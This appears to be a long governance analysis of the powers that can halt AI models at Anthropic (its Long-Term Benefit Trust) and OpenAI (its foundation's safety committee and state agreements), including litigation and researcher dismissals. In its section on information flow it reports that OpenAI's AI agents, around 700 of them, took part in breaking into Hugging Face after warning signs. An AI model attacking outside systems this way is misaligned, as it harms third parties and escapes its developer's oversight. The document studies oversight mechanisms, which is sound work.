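Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to a public mission while it raised money from investors. Like the example trust, it is a non-charitable purpose trust under Delaware law, normally with five trustees. It has operated within a listed company since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The trust's main power is to choose most of the directors, who can order a model to be halted. The trust cannot give that order itself.

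Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its offering, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law professor John Morley and his co-authors helped design the trust and described it in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Morley has written that the trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with this mission. Releasing a powerful model could serve such a purpose, but so could holding it back, so trustees who never intervened could plausibly say that they had struck the right balance.

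### Five classes of share

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, three of which carry votes but no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
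| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General votes cover matters put to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the other three directors. The founders' share therefore decides those three seats but has no vote on the trust's four. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' share, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

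### From a trustee to a halted model

If a trustee concludes that a model Anthropic is about to release is too dangerous, the trust can stop the release only indirectly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

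The trustee first has to learn about the danger. Anthropic's charter required it to warn the trust before certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements just before the offering, gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary release to customers fits neither example. The trustee then has to persuade the other trustees, who can advise the board or replace some of its members. A majority of directors must overrule the chief executive, and the staff must carry out the decision.

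If the trustees had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four steps (learning in time, agreeing among themselves, winning the board's backing and getting the order carried out), they would succeed at all four 41% of the time. The example trust skips the board, so its chance would be 51%. These numbers are invented, and they don't account for the days or weeks the model could stay in use while the trustees replace directors.

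The trust can also choose a majority of the board, but in early October 2026 it did not have one because it had filled only three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the other three board seats. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would normally have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over halting a model. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the fourth seat, but it was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

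Even a full board may not give the trustees a reliable majority. According to the same summary, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust chooses that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, and the founders' share fills three others. If management and staff both oppose the trustees, the designated director may give management its fourth vote.

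Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, explains that Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over the board. A senior manager can therefore help block one of the trust's choices.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The rule on the designated director is probably one way they could do it. Whether that is a weakness depends on which group has kept to the original purpose. Employees who joined Anthropic for its mission could stop a captured trust from installing a careless director. But they depend on the company for their pay, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports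 that they lose their voting stock if they join a rival. At OpenAI in 2023, staff sided with the chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him.

Acting through directors has advantages. A board can delay training, pay for better security or replace the chief executive, whereas the example trust can only tell the developer to stop. Both members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills. Managers who know that the trustees could replace a director may also listen to the trustees earlier, which could give the trust influence that outsiders don't see.

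### Trustees who elect trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, it said that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has a say in who oversees it, though apparently not a veto.

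A one-year term makes it easy to replace a trustee who does nothing, but also one who causes trouble. The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights suggested that judges please whoever can reappoint them. At the Trust, the other trustees decide on reappointment, and they could decline to re-elect a dissenting colleague without proving misconduct to a court.

The trust's membership has changed quickly. The only one of its first five trustees who remains is the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. When Zachary Robinson left, Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, would join, but Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by October 2026. Anthropic announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October.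 The trust then had four trustees, Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and one empty seat.

At least five trustees have left in about three years, or roughly one departure per seat every three years. At that rate, the 20 replacements per seat in the earlier arithmetic would take about 60 years instead of 200. The rate may fall, because new institutions often lose members early and some of these trustees left because their other work might have created a conflict of interest. Until it does, the trust will depend heavily on what new trustees learn from colleagues who joined only recently.

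The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, raised the concern that the trust had lost two AI safety experts, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, and might not replace them with others in the field. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields the trustees are meant to cover, but the four in office in October came from global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Because so many experts work for developers, the trust may have gained independence at the expense of expertise. The trustees can hire advisers, but they still have to recognise when the advice calls for a confrontation.

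The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and that the founders' involvement could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. While the founders remain involved, they can also tell new trustees what they intended.

### After the founders

The founders' share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders belong to the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone, because no other holder could elect most of the board. When the founders leave, the trust would therefore lose its strongest rival around the time that nobody is left to explain the original purpose.

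Under the prospectus, the directors will also divide at that stage into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. An investor who bought a majority of the Class A shares would then need several years to replace even the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Longer terms could also slow the trustees down. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove members of a board with staggered terms only for cause, unless the charter allows otherwise. If Anthropic's charter did not preserve the trust's right to remove its directors at any time, trustees who wanted a halt might have to wait for a term to end or prove misconduct.

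Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share to pass to someone the mission does not bind. It told investors that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit, but this is much weaker protection than the trust, because the new holder would elect most of the directors who decide what public benefit requires and would owe no duty as a trustee. A government, a buyer of the company or an investor could each interpret the mission to suit itself.

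Under the charter in force before the offering, the trust could not give up its share on its own, because converting it into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stockholder. This is a useful safeguard against captured trustees, but it would not stop the conversion if both the trustees and the stockholders wanted it.

### The override

In 2023, Morley and his co-authors described three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the board or with the stockholders, and a "failsafe" allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to make one without the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. The trust's designers treated it as an experiment and wanted a way out if it went badly.

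The 2023 accounts gave no figure for this supermajority, and outsiders could only speculate about it for three years. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited a press report that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares. That narrowed the group that could override the trust but did not show how many of them had to agree. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the trust agreement, which was secret.

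In October 2026 loops found no override in the charter either and inferred that it was in the trust agreement. The charter also implied that the trust had signed a voting agreement, which might limit its choice of directors. loops called on Anthropic to publish both documents. Nineteen days later, according to Rijo, Anthropic made the trust's rules public by filing the trust agreement, along with an agreement between the founders, as an exhibit to its prospectus.

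The failsafe has probably survived the offering in some form, but the evidence is indirect. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, which is consistent with either a surviving override or a rule that always requires the trustees' consent. Neither the Reuters report nor Mowshowitz's ten main conclusions mentions a stockholder supermajority. Only the wording of the trust agreement can settle whether the failsafe remains and what majority it requires.

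The founders' new share of the vote could matter more than the exact threshold. Suppose that overriding the trust takes 75% of all general votes and that the founders' 50.1% counts towards it. The founders would then need 24.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. At a threshold of 85%, they would need about 70% of them. They already control some of those votes, because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares and two charities have given Dario Amodei the right to vote their stock. Outside investors could not reach a supermajority without the founders.

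On those assumptions, the offering protected the trust from investors but left it more exposed to the founders, two of whom run the company. This conclusion would not hold if the agreement excludes the founders' share from the count or requires each class to approve separately.

The example deed shares one fault with Anthropic's arrangement as it stood until October, since nothing in it requires anyone to publish the rules. The settlor adds a short tenth clause:

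*10. The trustees shall publish this deed, the developer's promises and any change to either. They shall announce every vacancy among the trustees and enforcers within seven days.*

Publishing the promises will also help the developer's lawyers look for gaps in them. The lawyers would have had a copy anyway, so the public gains more from the clause than they do.

### Who can take the trustees to court

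*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Morley and his co-authors as saying that the company could enforce the agreement in 2023, and so could stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. They did not state how much or how long. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the offering, even 1% of the company would have cost $15 billion.

Neither the stockholders nor the company has much reason to sue trustees for leaving a profitable model running. Stockholders would bear part of the cost of a halt. The company could sue only if its board or managers decided to, and the trustees choose most of the board and are supposed to check the managers. Both are better suited to stopping trustees who do too much. The public, who would suffer most from a failure to halt, appear to have no right to sue the trustees, unless the agreement filed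 in October added one.

Such a case would be hard to win anyway because the trustees' purpose is broad. As in the A Trust case, a court would probably ask whether reasonable trustees could have struck the same balance. Clause 3(c) of the example deed requires regular estimates and written reasons, but Anthropic's trustees are not known to have a similar duty, so an enforcer might be unable to identify a clear breach.

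Delaware's law on public benefit corporations also lets stockholders sue the directors, rather than the trustees, for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. In a listed company, the stockholders suing must hold at least $2 million of stock. An outsider would have had trouble buying such a stake before the offering, but a group worried about AI safety could now buy one on the market. Such a suit would rarely succeed, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. But it might force the company to disclose how it decided to release a dangerous model.

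### Too weak, or too free of investors

In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors may put the mission ahead of profit, but stockholders elect them and can replace them for doing so. The trust was designed to solve this problem by letting people who own no stock in the company choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic hoped that directors chosen this way would balance profit and mission properly at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

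*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replied that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. That criticism was fair when the agreement was secret and the trust could not yet elect a majority of the board. It is somewhat weaker now that the trust has that right and ordinary investors have little voting power. The same doubt now applies to the founders, because nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the trustees would remove a director to block a model release the founders wanted.

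The trust's public record does little to resolve this. It consists largely of appointments and a closing commentary of at most two pages in the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which Anthropic itself publishes. In February 2026, when the trust was more than two years old, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed, so the decision does not prove they were powerless.

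Other critics object that the company answers too little to its investors. The prospectus warns holders of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Most of that weakness comes from the founders' share rather than the trust. But Fried and Reiter favoured Anthropic's structure partly for its stockholder override. If the founders can now block that override, outside investors no longer have the check that Fried and Reiter valued.

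Investors knew these terms when they bought the shares, and weak voting rights are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may only mean that founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. The data also include very few companies in which a trust could deliberately give up profit.

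*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (Irish Times, 2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Kahn (2026) expected the offering to put increasing pressure on the structure, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Public stockholders can apply little of that pressure by voting, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would reduce the savings of employees who own stock, and those employees decide who gets the designated director's seat if the nominating committee rejects the trust's choice.

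## OpenAI's foundation, its safety committee and the attorneys general

A committee of the charity that controls OpenAI can halt a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trust can stop a model only through the company's board. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, two state attorneys general obtained written commitments to protect the committee's power.

### The founding purpose and the dismissal of 2023

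OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in this case means all of humanity. Like Anthropic's purpose, this mission is broad enough to justify either releasing or withholding a powerful model.

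A separate document, the OpenAI Charter, contains a more specific promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project has compatible values and comes close to building such an AI first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now regards this promise.

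OpenAI added a for-profit business in 2019, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it, and investors could not remove the directors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire any employee who left. Most of the staff, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman came back. Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

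According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. But Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly because they thought the safety mission required it. Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a failure of guardians, because it nearly destroyed the company and some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

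These readings conflict less than they seem to. If directors cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, they cannot judge whether a model is safe, so a loss of trust can threaten the mission even when no particular model is dangerous. But the board never ordered anyone to halt a model. It used the much larger power of dismissing the chief executive, on whom many employees thought their jobs and shares depended, and it gave them little explanation. The revolt shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if the staff can leave together, but it is weaker evidence of how they would react to a delayed release.

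### What the restructuring kept

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, worked with her. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in 2025. That September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce that requirement, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

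In the restructuring, completed in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of it. Separately from that stake, the foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give the foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them.

OpenAI accepted the main terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings made her decision not to object conditional on similar commitments. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the one at Anthropic, where directors balance the mission against those interests. However, it does not specify how much danger is too much, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation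 of "safety and security".

The foundation's wealth makes the rule harder to follow. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, and in March 2026 the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A halt that reduced the company's value by 10% would therefore cost the foundation about $20 billion, or twenty years of grants at that rate. Directors have to ignore this loss when they make safety decisions, although they are also responsible for the grants. The Hershey trustees had a similar interest in the profits of the company they controlled.

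### The power to halt a release

OpenAI normally decides on a release in two steps. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. The California Attorney General's memorandum confirms that the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the foundation, may demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

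The memorandum lets the committee act whether or not a model has crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds. This matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds and can change them, as it was doing in August 2026. If the committee could act only when a model crossed a threshold, the company could weaken the committee by raising the threshold. However, the clause allows the committee to act without requiring it to, so members who never halted anything would not breach it.

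It is also unclear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. The halt clause suggests that it can unless the committee objects. But another clause requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If that means every release needs approval, a deadlocked committee would block a release, which it would not do if it only had a right to object. OpenAI has to give the contract to California's Attorney General but has not published it.

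The clause may not cover every dangerous model either. The strongest measure it names is halting a release, but the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees development, so it could probably require a pause in training or testing as a safety measure. That power is not explicit in the memorandum, and a company that wanted to keep running a model internally could dispute it.

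Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested the delay of a model twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony supports a prediction by Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. It also suggests that a narrow power can work where the much larger one failed in 2023. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. The delays may have been short ones that the chief executive accepted, which would be a much easier test of the committee's power than a long delay that he opposed.

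### Who sits on the committee

Altman and three other directors sat on the safety committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that their first task was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left that September, when the committee became an oversight body under Kolter, a computer scientist. The memorandum now bars the committee's chair from the company's board but lets him attend board meetings and see the papers directors receive.

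The committee's other members have less protection, because the memorandum sets no terms of office or qualifications for them and does not limit the reasons for removing them. The foundation's board chooses the committee and also chooses its own successors. Most of that board's members are also directors of the company, so they can replace the committee members who check the company's board.

This overlap also weakens the foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors, because most of the people who hold that right would have to use it against themselves. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In July 2026, OpenAI added two more directors who sit on both boards, David Vélez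 and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is an OpenAI customer.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment met Delaware's requirement that the foundation have a second independent director within a year. California's slightly different wording calls for a "current" director to serve only the foundation, which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

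Christiano writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk for the whole industry at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these estimates are subjective. If one OpenAI model accounted for an eighth of the 4%, and the loss of control would cause a disaster as the example deed defines one, clause 3(b) of the deed would require trustees to suspend the model. No published rule requires Christiano's committee to act at any particular level of risk.

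The committee may also lack the means to find out what the company is doing. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

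The Hugging Face breach shows why this matters. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server, the company repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its models were responsible. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. The coalition, a critic of OpenAI, can see only public information, so the committee may have had more help and information than the coalition could find.

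### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general obtained good access to information about changes in OpenAI's structure, but less about decisions on particular models.

| Event | What OpenAI must tell California |
|---|---|
| Control of the company changes | 21 days' notice |
| The company's mission changes | 21 days' notice |
| The foundation loses rights attached to its Class N shares | 21 days' notice |
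| Either headquarters leaves California | 21 days' notice |
| The committee's authority changes materially | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| A committee member is replaced | No specific notice |
| The committee allows the release of a model it has doubts about | No specific notice |

California's Attorney General can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the four changes that require 21 days' notice. Senior people from the company must meet with the office every quarter, and the foundation's directors must do so twice a year. Officials could ask about a model at these meetings if they already knew of a reason to ask.

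If OpenAI broke the terms, California could sue in the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no penalty, so the court would choose a remedy, such as an order to comply. The Attorney General also keeps the ordinary powers to supervise charities and can withdraw the promise not to object if OpenAI left out important facts. A case over a changed share right would be fairly simple, but one over the committee's failure to halt a model would be much harder because the memorandum leaves that decision to the committee.

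A newer state law, SB 53, gives California's Attorney General a separate power to seek penalties when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. The law enforces only the framework the developer has chosen. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

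The officials also have reasons to go easy on OpenAI. The memorandum that protects the safety committee also protects OpenAI's role as a California employer. Its introduction describes the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars that the company brings to the state each year, and its first term keeps both headquarters there. A halt that threatened those jobs would put an attorney general under the same kind of pressure that Mike Fisher faced in the Hershey dispute.

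The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. But a future attorney general and a future management could agree in writing to end it, and the text does not require them to ask a court or tell the public. The foundation can also give up its control, since its board alone decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares. It would probably have to give notice first because control of the company would change, but after 21 days California would need grounds to stop it. Clause 6(c) of the example deed forbids this kind of surrender.

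### A donor's attempt to enforce the purpose

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission for profit. He also accused Microsoft of assisting the breach. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to charity, according to Fortune (2026).

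After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to bring the claim about the charitable trust and two for a related claim of unjust enrichment, as Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* explains. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

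The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed this to the Daily Journal and said he would appeal. The case leaves open the possibility that donors can enforce a founding purpose. Musk's claim reached trial, whereas the Herzog Foundation's claim against the University of Bridgeport failed because the foundation had no standing.

A time limit can defeat a claim that an organization has drifted from its original purpose. A donor who sues at the first small change may have too little evidence of a breach, but by the time the change is obvious, it may be too late to sue. In OpenAI's case, the nonprofit still had formal control of the business in 2021. A professional enforcer with regular access to the organization's papers would be better placed than a donor to sue in time.

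Musk was also an awkward person to defend the mission, because he owned a competing AI company. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI argued he should also lose because he had tried to hire its employees for a rival business, but the jury did not need to consider this defence. His competing interest does not mean he was wrong about a broken promise. The suit also benefited the public in one way, because Kolter testified about the committee's two delays.

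### Three dismissals and the flow of information

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently.

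OpenAI says an investigation found that all three dismissed researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said there was a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

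The researchers dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had done it. The researchers say the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while he worked on it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

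Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and employees can break a rule while trying to help an outside investigator. OpenAI has not published its findings, so nobody outside the company can check. For shutdown authority, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. Staff who cannot tell which contacts with outsiders are safe will probably share less, and a committee of part-time directors depends heavily on what staff tell it and its outside advisers.

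The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside it. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and may publish the limits on its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, has agreed to only six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

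Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible partners. Still, OpenAI chose its own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, and it can decline to renew the agreements.

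### The evidence clause

In clause 5(d) of the example deed, the developer promises not to punish anyone who gives the enforcers evidence. A developer could get around this by dismissing the person for breaking a confidentiality rule, and the enforcers would have no way to tell whether that was the real reason. The deed also sets no time limit for suing the developer. Delaware normally allows three years for a broken contract, the same period that defeated Musk. It lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 agree on a longer one, up to 20 years. The settlor adds an eleventh clause:

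*11. (a) The trustees shall obtain these further promises from the developer: to publish rules on what its staff may tell the enforcers and the trustees' evaluators; to give the enforcers its reasons and evidence within seven days if it dismisses anyone who has dealt with them in the past two years; and, if the trustees challenge the dismissal in court, to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway.*

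*(b) The developer shall agree that its promises to the trustees involve more than $100,000, and that the trustees may sue over a broken promise for 20 years.*

Under paragraph (a), the developer can still remove someone at once if it believes they are stealing secrets. But employees who expect to be fired for real misconduct could contact the enforcers first, just to make themselves harder to fire. The clause also does little for an engineer who has watched colleagues leave and decides not to contact the enforcers.
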